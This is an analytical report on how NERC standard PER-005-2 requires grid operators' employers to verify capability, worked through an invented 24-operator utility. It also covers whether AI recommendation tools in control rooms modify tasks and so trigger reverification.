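# Verifying grid operator capability under NERC PER-005 when tasks change

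## Who are the system operators, and what does PER-005 ask of their employers?

System operators are the control room employees who run the high-voltage electricity grid, or direct others in running it, in real time. In the United States and much of Canada, they work under legally binding standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body. One of these standards, PER-005-2, requires grid companies to base their operators' training on a list of the tasks those operators perform, and to verify that each operator can perform his or her assigned tasks.

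### One task on one shift

The standards apply to the Bulk Electric System (BES), roughly all lines and equipment at 100 kilovolts (kV) and above. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, uses that threshold in its manual on transmission operations. NERC's definition starts from the same voltage, then adds and removes particular kinds of equipment.

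Control rooms never close, so operators work in shifts. They watch flows and voltages, direct the switching that lets field crews work safely on a line, answer alarms and talk to operators in neighbouring control rooms. On many shifts nothing much goes wrong, but when something does, it is often an overload.

An invented utility has 24 system operators and a line that can carry 400 megawatts (MW) continuously. (Engineers rate lines in megavolt-amperes, but megawatts keep the arithmetic simple.) A parallel line trips in a storm, and its power shifts onto this one, raising the flow to 430 MW. An overloaded conductor heats up, stretches and sags towards whatever is underneath, so the operator has limited time to respond, depending on the line's ratings. *Understanding PJM Ratings*, a guide from the software firm Simple Thread, describes three ratings: a normal rating for continuous load, an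 emergency rating that typically holds for between 15 minutes and 4 hours, and a "load dump" rating for 15 minutes at most. If the line's emergency rating is 460 MW, it can carry the 430 MW for a limited time while the operator works to reduce the flow.

The operator first confirms the 430 MW reading, for example against the meter at the other end of the line, because a failed meter can set off the same alarm. The usual remedy is redispatch, in which one power plant raises its output and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, lowers its output. If each megawatt shifted between two particular plants takes 0.3 MW off the line, removing the 30 MW excess requires shifting 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 MW. Shifting the same 100 MW between the wrong pair of plants would not help, or would make the overload worse.

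The operator also has to check that the redispatch won't leave another line at risk of overload, because PJM runs its grid so that loadings stay within limits immediately after any single failure. The operator then arranges the redispatch, watches the flow drop below 400 MW and logs the event. If the overload persists and endangers equipment, PJM's rules require the line's owner to disconnect it, after calling PJM if there is time to study where the power will go instead.

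### Who runs the grid and who writes the rules

NERC classifies grid organisations by function, and one company can perform several functions. A Transmission Operator runs the lines and substations in its area and keeps them within limits. The invented utility is a Transmission Operator. A Balancing Authority keeps generation matched to demand and to agreed power exchanges with neighbouring areas. A Reliability Coordinator has the widest view of the grid and can order the others to act. PJM is the Reliability Coordinator for its whole region and the Transmission Operator for most of it, though American Electric Power remains the Transmission Operator for its own facilities at or below 138 kV.

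Much of the hands-on work happens in the local control centres of utilities such as PECO and PPL Electric, whose staff carry out PJM's instructions and can act alone to protect people or equipment. The previous version of the training standard left these staff out. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2014) recounts that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the federal agency with authority over grid reliability, called this a "reliability gap". FERC pointed to PJM, New York and New England, which all relied on such local centres and together had a peak load above 200 gigawatts. PER-005-2 added these staff by covering any Transmission Owner whose control room staff can act independently. NERC's glossary reserves the capitalised title "System Operator" for staff at the other three kinds of organisation, but the duty to verify capability is the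 same for both groups, and both are system operators in the ordinary sense.

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress made FERC responsible for approving and enforcing reliability rules. FERC certified NERC in July 2006 as the body that writes them. NERC drafts a standard with the industry, puts it to a vote of stakeholders and then of its board, and submits it to FERC. FERC can also order NERC to write a new standard or change an old one. NERC delegates most auditing and enforcement to six Regional Entities.

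FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) approved PER-005-2 on 19 June 2014, and the standard took effect on 1 July 2016, after a two-year lead time. A later FERC statement on the paperwork its training rules require still lists this version. Canadian provinces adopt standards separately, sometimes slowly. AESO's *Operations Personnel Training*, the version from Alberta's grid operator, does not take effect until 1 July 2029.

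### The task list and the training built on it

The full text of the standard, NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, contains six requirements.

| Requirement | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reliability Coordinators, Balancing Authorities, Transmission Operators | Train system operators through a systematic approach based on a task list |
| R2 | Transmission Owners with independent control room staff | Do the same for those staff |
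| R3 | All organisations under R1 and R2 | Verify each person's capability on assigned tasks, and again within six months when a task is new or modified |
| R4 | Those under R1 and R2 with responsibilities for the most critical limits | Give emergency training that uses simulation |
| R5 | Organisations under R1 | Train support staff on how their work affects the listed tasks |
| R6 | Generator Operators with central dispatch centres | Train dispatchers on how their work affects the grid |

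The "most critical limits" in R4 are Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits, whose violation could cause instability or cascading outages across a wide area.

Everything in R1 to R3 depends on the task list. Each entry is formally a "BES company-specific Real-time reliability-related task", or "reliability-related task" for short. Each company writes its own list, using a method it must document, and reviews the list every calendar year. Two neighbouring utilities can therefore have quite different lists and both comply. NERC offers a sample entry that is very close to the overloaded line example: given a violation of an operating limit, the operator applies the correct procedure and brings the loading back within normal limits. NERC likes this example because success is measured by a number that anyone can check.

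A systematic approach to training means building the training from an analysis of the job, then delivering it, assessing the learners and revising the programme. NERC divides it into five phases. For the overloaded line at the invented utility they might go as follows:

- **Analysis.** Trainers and experienced operators work out what the task demands, such as knowing the ratings, finding the right procedure and knowing which plants relieve which lines.
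- **Design.** They set objectives and a standard of performance, for instance a loading below 400 MW within 20 minutes.
- **Development.** They write the lesson and build a simulator scenario around a tripped line.
- **Implementation.** The 24 operators take the course, and instructors assess them.
- **Evaluation.** At least once a year the utility looks at whether the training works. If half the operators keep calling the wrong plant, the lesson needs rewriting.

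NERC does not require any particular model, and PER-005-2 leaves more to the employer than its predecessor did. The earlier version required at least 32 hours of emergency training per operator every 12 months. NERC removed that minimum, reasoning that each company's own analysis should set the hours. With this flexibility, a weak analysis weakens every later step. If a skill is left out of the task list or a task's description, those steps are unlikely to reveal the omission.

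### Certificate, training and verification

An operator's certification and the employer's check that the operator can do the job fall under separate rules, though people outside the industry tend to assume that a certified operator has passed such a check.

NERC issues the certificate, which belongs to the individual. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) requires companies to staff their real-time desks with certificate holders. For a Transmission Operator, the certificate must show minimum competency in five areas: transmission operations, emergency preparedness, system operations, protection and control, and voltage. Reliability Coordinators need staff with the broadest certificate, which covers eight areas. Someone without a certificate may perform reliability-related tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same desk, who keeps ultimate responsibility.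 Candidates earn the certificate by passing a general examination, which cannot show whether they know which of the invented utility's plants relieves which line.

The employer delivers training under R1 or R2. The training records list who was trained, the course title and the dates, so they are good evidence that people attended but poor evidence of their skill.

Verification is the employer's recorded check that a named operator can perform a listed task. The evidence can be a supervisor's check sheet with the operator's name, the date and the task, or the results of a learning assessment.

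Suppose an operator joins the invented utility after twenty years in another state. She already holds a valid NERC certificate and may know more about power systems than her instructors. The utility must still verify that she can perform every reliability-related task it assigns to her, because its lines, procedures and software are new to her. If the utility were a PJM member, she would also need PJM's own certification. Among other things, PJM expects operators to know how to compare the system's actual response with the one they wanted.

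### The software on the desk

Operators see the grid through an energy management system (EMS), a suite of programs that gathers measurements from substations every few seconds and displays them. Some measurements are always missing or wrong, so a program called the state estimator computes the set of voltages and flows that best fits all the measurements. Contingency analysis starts from that estimate, simulates the loss of each important line, transformer or generator in turn, and lists the losses that would push part of the grid past its limit. An alarm processor sorts the many alerts that follow a disturbance. FERC named all three as critical applications in 2007, according to NERC's petition.

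Operators depend heavily on these programs. If failed data links or lost analysis tools leave PJM's grid in an unknown state, PJM treats that as an emergency, and its operators have 30 minutes to get back within proven limits. But the state estimator and contingency analysis only describe the grid as it is, or as it would be after a failure, so the operator still has to find the remedy.

Other software proposes actions. Dispatch programs have for many years calculated how much each generator should produce. Newer tools based on large language models read procedures and past cases and suggest a next step. An automated recommendation is an action, proposed by any kind of software, that the operator may accept, change or reject.

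A current example is Genie, a tool used at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid. Genie comes from the software company OATI and helps staff review requests to take lines and generators out of service. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described it as a pilot that would detect anomalies in requests and recommend next steps based on procedures and similar past events. Operators would still make the final decision. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the project began with several months of listening sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff.

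Genie has since moved from trial into use, according to its vendor. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro, an OATI executive, describes the tool as "live in a production environment" in an account of a 2026 industry panel where CAISO presented its results. Each night it analyses more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Reviewing a day's outages had taken around 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro gives no figures for how often Genie's flags or suggestions are wrong, or how often reviewers notice. Asked about critical events that a model misses, the panel answered in part that people provide a second line of defence. That is true only to the extent that people resist automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of a warning, without checking other available information.

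NERC counts people who coordinate outages for the current or next day as support staff. R5 of PER-005-2 requires their employer to train them, but R3 does not require it to verify their capabilities. Some readers of Genie's nightly reports may well be support staff, while R3 clearly covers the operators at the real-time desks.

Tools for the real-time desk look less mature. Researchers at NREL, a US Department of Energy national laboratory, built eGridGPT, which analyses procedures, suggests actions and tests them on a simulated copy of the grid before the operator decides. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a slide deck from the same laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, lists obstacles to such tools: confidentiality agreements that restrict access to training data, extreme events that no model has trained on, and security rules that keep utilities off the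 cloud. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities already use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

Suppose the invented utility installs a tool like eGridGPT to help with overloaded lines. The alarm at 430 MW now comes with a proposal to raise one plant's output by 100 MW and lower another's by the same amount. The operator no longer has to work out the remedy, but must judge whether the proposed one is right. The utility must decide whether this is still the task on which it verified its 24 operators.

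## What does the duty to verify capability require?

The hypothetical utility needs to know what its first verification had to cover before it can decide whether its new software requires another. Requirement R3 defines that scope, and its part 3.1 covers new and modified tasks. The accompanying Measure M3 lists the kinds of evidence a company can present.

### Who verifies whom, and on which tasks

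The employer must verify capability. NERC does not require an outside examiner, so a company can do all the checking itself. Generator Operators must train their central dispatchers but have no duty to verify their capability.

The duty covers staff "assigned to perform" the listed tasks. If the invented utility assigns one of its 24 operators only to the desk that directs switching, it has to verify her only on the switching tasks. R3 has no provision for sampling, so if the utility lists 60 tasks and assigns all of them to all 24 operators, it must complete 24 × 60 = 1,440 separate verifications. The duty does not cover tasks the utility left off its list, however much the grid depends on them.

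Part 3.1 gives a company six months to verify people on a new or modified task, but it omits the word "assigned". Read literally, it requires the invented utility to verify all 24 operators on a modified task, including any who never perform it. The matching paragraph on evidence refers to "applicable personnel", which could support a narrower reading. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2014) uses a similar phrase but does not discuss the difference. A utility that verifies everyone satisfies both readings.

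R3 requires verification "at least once", which is enough if the task doesn't change. If a utility verified an operator in 2016 on restoring a blacked-out area and the task has stayed the same, R3 never requires another check, even if the operator hasn't had to restore anything since. Other parts of the standard soften this a little. In Order No. 742 (Federal Register, 2010), FERC approved the previous version of the standard and found that any systematic approach to training includes continual training to refresh operators' knowledge. One utility, KCP&L, had argued that routine tasks don't need it. But a refresher course produces a training record, and the company can comply without testing anyone again on the task itself.

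R3 also gives no date by which a new operator must first be verified. On a cautious reading, the utility should verify her capability before she performs the task on her own, because once it assigns her the task, it is supposed to have verified that she can do it.

### The evidence, and what the standard leaves to the company

Under M3, evidence "may be" check sheets, learning assessments, or any other record of capability to perform the tasks that has the employee's name and the date. These are only examples, so a company can offer something else. For the overloaded line, a check sheet could consist of an operator's name, "relieve transmission overload" and a date in March. That would match NERC's description, but an outsider could not tell from it whether the operator had cleared a real overload on shift, cleared a simulated one, or described the steps aloud. M3 doesn't require the assessor's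 name or the conditions of the test. A learning assessment usually contains more detail, since it has questions and a score, but it can be a written quiz on redispatch.

Companies must keep their evidence from the past three years or since their last compliance audit, whichever period is longer. But a company may verify an operator's capability only once in that operator's career. If the invented utility threw out its 2016 check sheets after an audit, it could later have trouble showing that it had ever verified operators who still work there. It makes sense to keep each record for as long as the operator performs the task.

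Utilities noticed early that the text prescribes no method of verification. NERC's *Consideration of Comments on Initial Ballot* collects the objections of companies that voted against the previous version, PER-005-1. Puget Sound Energy wrote that "verify" needed clarifying because auditors might expect simulator results. It also asked how large a modification had to be to require a new verification. NERC's drafting team replied that companies could use a simulator to verify competency but didn't have to, and that each company would determine its own process. The team did not address the question about modifications.

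R3 sets no pass mark either. The hypothetical utility could require a perfect run through an overload scenario or seven right answers out of ten on a quiz, and the two would count equally under R3. R3 also doesn't specify what to do when an operator fails. The utility then has no verification to show for that operator on that task, and must decide for itself whether to retrain him, retest him or take him off the desk.

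The question of assessors' qualifications predates PER-005-1. The previous training standard required companies to identify their training staff, who had to be competent in both system operations and teaching. PER-005-1 dropped that sentence, and FERC asked whether the obligation still applied. Several companies wanted it restored, but the transmission company ITC said employers should judge trainers' competence when they hire them. According to the Federal Register, FERC found that competent trainers are inherent in any systematic approach to training, so the obligation remains enforceable under R1. NERC offered to consider making it explicit in a later version, but PER-005-2 still has no such sentence. FERC's finding also covers only training staff, which may not include a shift supervisor who only signs check sheets.

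There is a reasonable case for leaving so much open, because companies run very different networks with control rooms of very different sizes. A test designed for PJM would make little sense at a utility with 24 operators. The American Public Power Association told FERC that the standard struck the right balance among costs, flexibility and performance. But that flexibility also means that "verified" has no fixed meaning across companies. An operator who answered a few questions from a supervisor can have as complete a record as one who went through a demanding simulation.

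### How well a task must be done

The guidance attached to PER-005-2 helps with the missing pass mark, but it is only advice and appears under R1 and R2 rather than R3. NERC advises companies to write a measurable or observable performance standard for each task. The standard should specify how quickly, how accurately or to what quality the operator must do the task, or what response the customer must give. These criteria are alternatives, so a standard that covers only accuracy follows the guidance.

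In NERC's measurable example, which resembles the overloaded line, an operator succeeds by bringing the loading back within normal limits. The example has no time limit, so the utility added the 20 minutes in its performance standard itself. Without that limit, an operator who took two hours would pass, even though the line's emergency rating might have run out long before.

The observable example concerns a tag, the electronic record of a planned power transfer. When a tag is submitted for scheduling, the operator must ensure that it has all the required transmission rights, in line with the company's tariff and industry rules. The task produces no number, but an assessor can see whether the finished tag is correct.

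Both examples focus mainly on the result. An operator can get a line below 400 MW by working out which plants relieve it, asking a colleague, or accepting the software's proposal, and the loading looks the same in all three cases. NERC's phrase "the correct procedure" gives an assessor a reason to watch the steps as well. If the invented utility wants to check the reasoning, it can write that into the standard. For example, it could require the operator to name the plants that relieve the line and say how the redispatch will affect neighbouring lines before ordering it. An assessor can observe these answers too. The guidance leaves the choice to the company, and a company that copies NERC's examples will mostly be checking results.

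According to the guidance, a systematic approach determines whether the learner can perform the task acceptably "in either a training or on-the-job environment". A supervisor can therefore sign off a task after watching an operator do it on a live shift. This assessment is realistic, but the supervisor can only assess tasks that come up during the shift, and a rare emergency might not occur for years.

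### Simulation is for emergency training

R4 is a duty to train operators, separate from the duty in R3 to verify their capability, and it does not require companies to verify operators on a simulator. It applies to companies that control equipment with an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit, or that have protection systems or operating guides to deal with violations of such a limit. These companies must give their operators emergency training using a simulator or other technology that replicates how the grid behaves. A company that newly meets these criteria has 12 months to comply. Companies need training records showing that their operators completed the training, but R4 does not require anyone to grade the operators' performance.

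The simulator doesn't have to resemble the company's own grid. FERC asked in 2010 whether it should, and the only commenter on the point in favour was the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission. Opponents said that operators need to understand how equipment behaves in general, and that this understanding carries over from one network to another. They also objected to the cost, which Portland General Electric estimated at several hundred thousand dollars up front, plus engineers to keep the model current. ITC conceded that a simulator of the operator's own system would prepare people better for emergencies, but thought the cost could outweigh the benefit for small companies. FERC still saw value in custom simulators but did not require them.

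The argument from general principles is stronger for training than for verification. A generic simulator can teach an operator how power shifts when a line trips, but it can't show that she knows which two of the invented utility's plants relieve this particular line, and that local knowledge is a large part of what R3 is about. If the utility has a simulator of its own network, it therefore has good reason to use it for both training and verification. If it has only a generic one, it needs another way to verify the local part of the task.

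### Where the duty came from

The verification duty goes back to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which began in Ohio and cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to FERC's *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), the proposal that preceded Order No. 742, the official investigation found that some operators had not been adequately trained to recognise and respond to emergencies. This contributed to their poor grasp of the situation and their failure to declare an emergency while they could still have intervened. The investigators also urged NERC to require training for operators, their supervisors and IT support staff in recognising and responding to "abnormal automation system activity". PER-005-2 has no requirement on that subject, so a company's verification programme covers it only if the company puts it on its task list.

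The training standard in force after the blackout required an adequately trained staff and at least five days of emergency training a year. A related standard required Reliability Coordinators' operators to have a "comprehensive understanding" of their area. PER-005-1 replaced these general phrases with the task list and a duty, in Requirement R2, to verify each operator's capability to perform the listed tasks. The utility Dominion welcomed the change because it considered "comprehensive understanding" a matter of opinion and a task list clear and measurable. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, said the new standards would support reliability "by measuring competence against a list of specific task requirements".

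Others doubted the effort would be worth it. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, told NERC that two years was too short to identify the tasks and verify everyone on them with the operator time it had. PP&L, in Pennsylvania, warned that documenting every step would take trainers away from training. Southern Company expected auditors to disagree about what belonged on a task list. NERC answered that the intent was only to ensure that a list exists and that its tasks are specific to the company and related to reliability, and said it could not address how auditors would work.

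FERC also asked whether anyone could measure how well the standard worked. NERC replied that PER-005-1 was a training standard, not meant to address individual operators' performance beyond the requirements tied to the task list, and that real emergencies are too rare to provide useful ongoing data. NorthWestern, a northern plains utility, suggested using simulation to compare operators against a standard set of operating challenges. Platte River, a Colorado power supplier, thought common measures were unlikely to work because every network is laid out differently. FERC accepted that measuring this standard might be impracticable and encouraged NERC to finish its work on measures for reliability standards in general. PER-005-2 includes no common test like the one NorthWestern suggested, which would have shown whether companies' verifications meant roughly the same thing.

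The 2014 revision moved the duty from R2 to R3 and extended it to Transmission Owners' control room staff. NERC described the other edits to the requirement as minor clarifications. The statement of purpose changed more, shifting from competence to a method of training. The purpose of PER-005-1 was to ensure that system operators "are competent to perform" their reliability-related tasks, whereas the purpose of PER-005-2 is to ensure that personnel "are trained using a systematic approach". A purpose statement creates no duty of its own, and the obligation to verify remained. NERC's rationale for R3 also emphasizes training, describing verification as an opportunity to create a baseline from which a company can assess its training needs.

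That aim is modest, which explains some of the gaps. A company can find weaknesses in its training with a rough, one-time check, but it needs a more rigorous check to decide whether someone may run the grid alone at night.

In the United States, the duty to verify system operators took effect on 1 April 2013, two years after the start of the first calendar quarter following FERC's approval. It first applied to Transmission Owners' staff when PER-005-2 took effect. British Columbia made requirements R1 to R4 and R6 mandatory on 1 October 2016 and R5 a year later. Any later version would replace PER-005-2, so a utility should confirm with NERC which version is current before relying on an old copy.

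### What a missing verification counts for

NERC gives each requirement a risk factor, based on how much a violation could harm the grid, and a set of severity levels, based on how far a company fell short. Both help set the starting range for a penalty. NERC's *Violation Risk Factor and Violation Severity Level Justifications* explains the choices for PER-005-2. R3 is the only one of the six requirements with a High risk factor, which means a violation could lead to instability, to the grid splitting or to cascading failures. The drafting team reasoned that operators who can't complete their tasks could cause any of these. R4 is Medium because a company that skips the simulator must still train its operators for emergencies in other ways.

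The reasoning for R3 moves rather quickly from a missing check to a missing skill, when an operator's check sheets may not reflect their ability. The High rating still makes sense, because a company that hasn't checked its operators doesn't know which ones it can rely on. But the rating seems inconsistent with the rationale that treats verification as a baseline for planning courses. If a failure to verify could contribute to a cascading blackout, one would expect the standard to describe adequate verification.

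The severity level depends on the share of people whom the company has verified on all of their assigned tasks. The violation is Moderate if that share is at least 90% but less than 100%, High if it is at least 70% but less than 90%, and Severe if it is below 70%. R3 has no Lower level. The thresholds for the invented utility with 24 operators are as follows.

| Operators verified on all their tasks | Share of the 24 | Severity level |
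|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | No violation |
| 22 or 23 | 91.7% or 95.8% | Moderate |
| 17 to 21 | 70.8% to 87.5% | High |
| 16 or fewer | 66.7% or less | Severe |

The percentage depends on how many operators are fully verified, regardless of how many tasks each of the others is missing. Suppose eight of the invented utility's 24 operators each lack one of their 60 verifications. The utility has done 1,432 of 1,440 verifications, or 99.4%, but the violation is Severe because only 16 operators are fully verified. Now suppose 23 operators are fully verified and the last is working without ever having been verified on any task. The utility is missing 60 verifications, but the violation is only Moderate.

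Small control rooms also reach the higher severity levels with fewer incomplete verifications. If verification is incomplete for one operator out of ten, the completion rate is 90% and the violation is Moderate. One out of nine leaves 88.9%, which is High, and one out of three leaves 66.7%, which is Severe. A single overlooked check sheet can therefore put a small company at High or Severe, at least as a starting point.

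A missed six-month deadline under part 3.1 is in the High column, where the table has no percentages, so a company that verifies one operator a day late is at the same level as one that has verified nobody a year after changing the task. In the table, the six months also start when the task list changes, while under part 3.1 they start when the task itself changes. These dates can be months apart if a company is slow to update its list.

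## When does a changed tool or procedure trigger a new verification?

Part 3.1 of PER-005-2 gives a company six months to verify its operators again after "a modification or addition" of a reliability-related task. This is a reverification, though the standard doesn't use the word. An addition is easy to recognise because the company puts a new entry on its task list, but a modification is harder because NERC doesn't define the word, and its drafting team never answered Puget Sound Energy's question about how large a change has to be to count.

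The question matters more now that control room software has begun to propose actions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes how machine-learning tools can give operators real-time recommendations to help them decide faster at critical moments.

Suppose the invented utility starts using a tool of this kind on 1 March, and the overload alarm now arrives with a proposed redispatch. "Relieve a transmission overload" has been on the utility's task list for years, and it has verified all 24 operators on that task. It must reverify them only if this change counts as a modification of the task.

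### The case that only the tool is new

Part 3.1 requires a new verification when a task changes, and it doesn't mention tools, software or procedures. NERC's sample task for an overload gives a condition (a limit violation), an action (implement the correct procedure) and a result (loading back within normal limits). Installing the tool doesn't change the wording of that task. NERC's guidance also describes a performance standard as the desired outcome of a task, and the desired outcome at the invented utility is still a flow below 400 MW within 20 minutes.

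The old verifications also remain accurate. An operator who could work out the right pair of plants on 28 February can still do so on 1 March, and she will have to if the tool fails.

Treating every task the tool affects as modified would also create a lot of work. If the tool proposes actions for 12 of the invented utility's 60 tasks, that means 12 × 24 = 288 reverifications. If the vendor ships four major releases a year and each one triggers reverification, the total rises to 1,152 a year, or 80% of the 1,440 verifications the utility needed initially. A small training department would probably get through them with quick check sheets, which would give the utility little evidence of capability. Commenting on a draft of PER-005-2 in 2013, LCRA Transmission Services, a Texas utility, warned that trainers usually have several other duties and might cut corners to meet a deadline. LCRA was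 objecting to the two-year lead time for the whole standard, but trainers would face the same pressure here.

### The case that the task has changed

The utility's records cover operators' ability to work out which plants relieve a line, but not their ability to judge a finished proposal, and a person could be good at one and mediocre at the other.

NERC's sample wording can also support this view. The operator must implement the correct procedure "for the circumstances". When software proposes the remedy, she meets that requirement by judging whether the proposal suits the circumstances.

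The tool sizes a redispatch using stored figures for how much each plant affects each line. Suppose crews have taken a nearby line out for maintenance, so each megawatt shifted between the two plants now takes only 0.15 MW off the overloaded line instead of 0.3. The tool still uses the old figure and proposes the usual 100 MW. The operator accepts, and the flow falls by 15 MW to 415 MW. The line is still overloaded, and she has used up some of her 20 minutes. An operator who knew that the tool relied on stored figures, and that the maintenance had made them outdated, would have had a reason to check the proposal.

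Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, argued to NERC in 2013 that a systematic approach to training aims at correct task performance. If people could perform a task wrongly because they lack some piece of knowledge, it said, they need training in the whole task, not just a briefing on that piece. The utility was objecting to a draft requirement to teach support staff how their work affects operators' tasks. Applied to the control room, its argument suggests that knowing how the tool can go wrong is part of relieving an overload correctly.

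HSI's *The Real Challenge with PER-005 Compliance*, a training vendor's blog post, similarly recommends tying task lists to operators' real workflows. It lists training plans that no longer match current systems as one sign of a declining programme. HSI has an interest in frequent updates because it sells them, but it doesn't claim that every new system modifies a task.

This case is hard because PER-005-2 treats tasks and skills separately. A company lists its tasks, then works out the skills and knowledge each one needs. Part 3.1 applies only when a task changes. The hypothetical utility could therefore agree that its operators need a new skill, teach it to them under R1, and still maintain that the task has not changed since it verified them years ago.

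### How the task-list method decides

The standard largely leaves the choice between these views to the company's method for building its task list. R1 requires the method to be "defined and documented", and auditors can inspect it along with the list and the date of the last review. How much detail the method puts into each entry matters most.

One company might define a task only by its result, such as "given an overload, return the line to within its normal rating in 20 minutes." Another might list the steps: confirm the reading, identify the plants that relieve the line, calculate the shift, check the effect on other lines, order the redispatch, and watch the flow. A new tool or procedure can change the second definition without changing the first.

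| Change on the desk | Entry that states only the result | Entry that lists the steps |
|---|---|---|
| New screen layout for the same measurements | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The line's limit now varies with air temperature | Unchanged | Modified if a step relies on a fixed limit |
| Software proposes a redispatch | Unchanged | Modified, because reviewing a proposal replaces two steps |
| Software proposes switching a line out instead | Unchanged | Modified, because the remedy is different |
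| Software carries out the redispatch unless the operator stops it | Arguably modified, because the operator no longer produces the result | Modified |

These changes are realistic. FERC's *Supplemental Notice of Technical Conference on Increasing Market and Planning Efficiency* (2026) notes that transmission providers must already use ratings adjusted for air temperature. It also lists transmission switching and "topology optimization" software, which looks for useful ways to reconfigure the network, among the technologies that can get more out of existing lines. An operator who has only relieved overloads by redispatch would need different knowledge to judge a proposal to open a line. An entry that states only the result would still show no change, so such entries begin to seem too coarse here.

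Whether a new task goes on a company's list can also depend on when the company surveys its operators. LCRA told NERC that companies often ask operators to rate the importance of tasks on simple scales. If the hypothetical utility ran its survey before 1 March, nobody could have rated "judge the tool's proposal", because the utility did not yet have the tool. If it repeats the survey in the summer, the task may score high enough to go on the list.

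A company therefore has some incentive to write broad entries, since they rarely change and rarely trigger a reverification. Broad entries are also easier to maintain than a list full of keystrokes. But an auditor who compares the operating procedure with the task list may disagree with the company about what has changed. LCRA raised a similar concern about "in direct support", another undefined phrase in the draft. It expected companies and auditors to apply their own subjective measures, which might not match.

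The invented utility can avoid much of the argument by writing a rule into its method before the tool arrives. For example, a task could count as modified whenever the operator must make a decision, or rely on a source of information, that the last verification did not cover. Under that rule, adding a tool that makes recommendations would modify the task, but a new screen layout would not. Nor would routine software releases, unless they changed the kind of advice the tool gives or the information it displays with that advice.

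Alternatively, the utility could add one new task, "evaluate an automated recommendation before acting on it". Part 3.1 clearly covers additions, so the utility would not have to settle whether existing tasks were modified, and it would need 24 verifications instead of 288. However, an operator might pass a verification based on a redispatch proposal and still be unable to judge advice about voltage. Adding a few tasks, one for each kind of advice, would be a reasonable compromise.

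When a tool proposes actions, the view that the task has changed better describes operators' daily work. But the standard's text doesn't require that view, and a company with a clear method and task entries that specify only results can reasonably defend treating the task as unchanged to an auditor.

### When the six months begin

If the invented utility decides that its task has changed, Part 3.1 sets the verification deadline from the date of that change, which suggests 1 September. The severity table instead sets it from the date the task list changed. If the utility changes its list on a different day, the two deadlines will differ.

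| Date the invented utility changes its list | Deadline counted from the task (1 March) | Deadline counted from the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February, before the launch | 1 September | 1 August |
| 1 March | 1 September | 1 September |
| 1 December | 1 September | 1 June of the next year |
| 31 December of the next year | 1 September | 30 June of the year after that |

In the December case, operators could use the tool for 15 months before the later deadline. The long period in the last row follows from the review rule, which requires one review in each calendar year, not one every 12 months. A utility that reviewed its list in January, before the tool arrived, has done that year's review and can leave the next one until the end of the following year. If the deadline is counted from the list, the utility would then have about 28 months from the launch.

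The deadline is better counted from the change to the task than from the change to the company's list. Part 3.1 refers to the tasks "identified in" the list, which could be read to mean that a listed task changes only when its entry does. But a company could then postpone its duty by delaying its paperwork, which is very unlikely to be the aim. The matching paragraph on evidence also counts from the task, and the severity table is used only to grade a violation that has already been found. The invented utility should work to a deadline of 1 September, or 1 August if it changes its list in February.

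On this reading, if the utility changes the list in December and has verified nobody by then, it has been in violation since September. But the severity table's description of a late reverification would not fit until June, so an auditor would have to decide how to grade the violation between September and June.

The date of the modification can be unclear because software often goes through a trial first. If only engineers see the tool's proposals during the trial, the operators' work hasn't changed. If operators see live proposals from 15 January and may act on them, the task has arguably changed already and the verification deadline is 15 July. A staged launch creates several dates. If the utility extends the tool to voltage problems on 1 June, the deadline for those tasks is 1 December. The utility should record the day on which operators could first act on each kind of advice, and update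 its task list that same day.

The invented utility can also verify its operators before the modification. Part 3.1 asks for verification "within six months of" the modification and doesn't say that it must come afterwards. If the utility tests its operators in February on the version it will launch in March, it has verified them on the modified task before anyone relies on the tool. A late change by the vendor would weaken that evidence, so the utility should record which version it tested.

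### Why six months, and what happens in the meantime

NERC's published reasoning for PER-005-2 does not explain the six months in part 3.1. NERC did explain that R4, the simulator requirement, allows 12 months because a company that newly falls under it needs time to obtain the technology.

Shift patterns may partly explain the six-month limit, since a company can't take all its operators off the desk at once. But six months is generous for a single task. If a hypothetical utility with six crews of four sends one crew to training each week, it can reach all 24 operators in six weeks. In 26 weeks, every crew would attend at least four times.

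PER-005-2 does not bar an operator from using the tool before she is reverified. The certification standard requires supervision for people without a certificate, but the training standard has no equivalent for a certified operator who hasn't yet passed a check on a modified task. All 24 operators at the invented utility could use the tool from 1 March without being verified on it. If it produced ten recommendations a week, they would have handled about 260 before the deadline.

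A grace period makes sense for changes that a company cannot schedule. If a storm destroys a substation and the network has to run differently for a year, somebody must operate it the next morning. But a company chooses when to launch a software tool. The hypothetical utility could give each operator the tool only after that operator has passed verification, and have the others keep using the old procedure. During the six weeks of training, some operators would have the tool and others wouldn't, which would be awkward at shift handovers but workable.

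Operators on leave raise a smaller problem of the same kind. Suppose one of the 24 is on parental leave from 1 February to 1 November. Part 3.1 covers "each of its personnel" and has no exception or extension for absence. Read literally, it requires the invented utility to verify her by 1 September, while she is still on leave. If the utility doesn't, it misses the deadline for her, even though the other 23 have passed.

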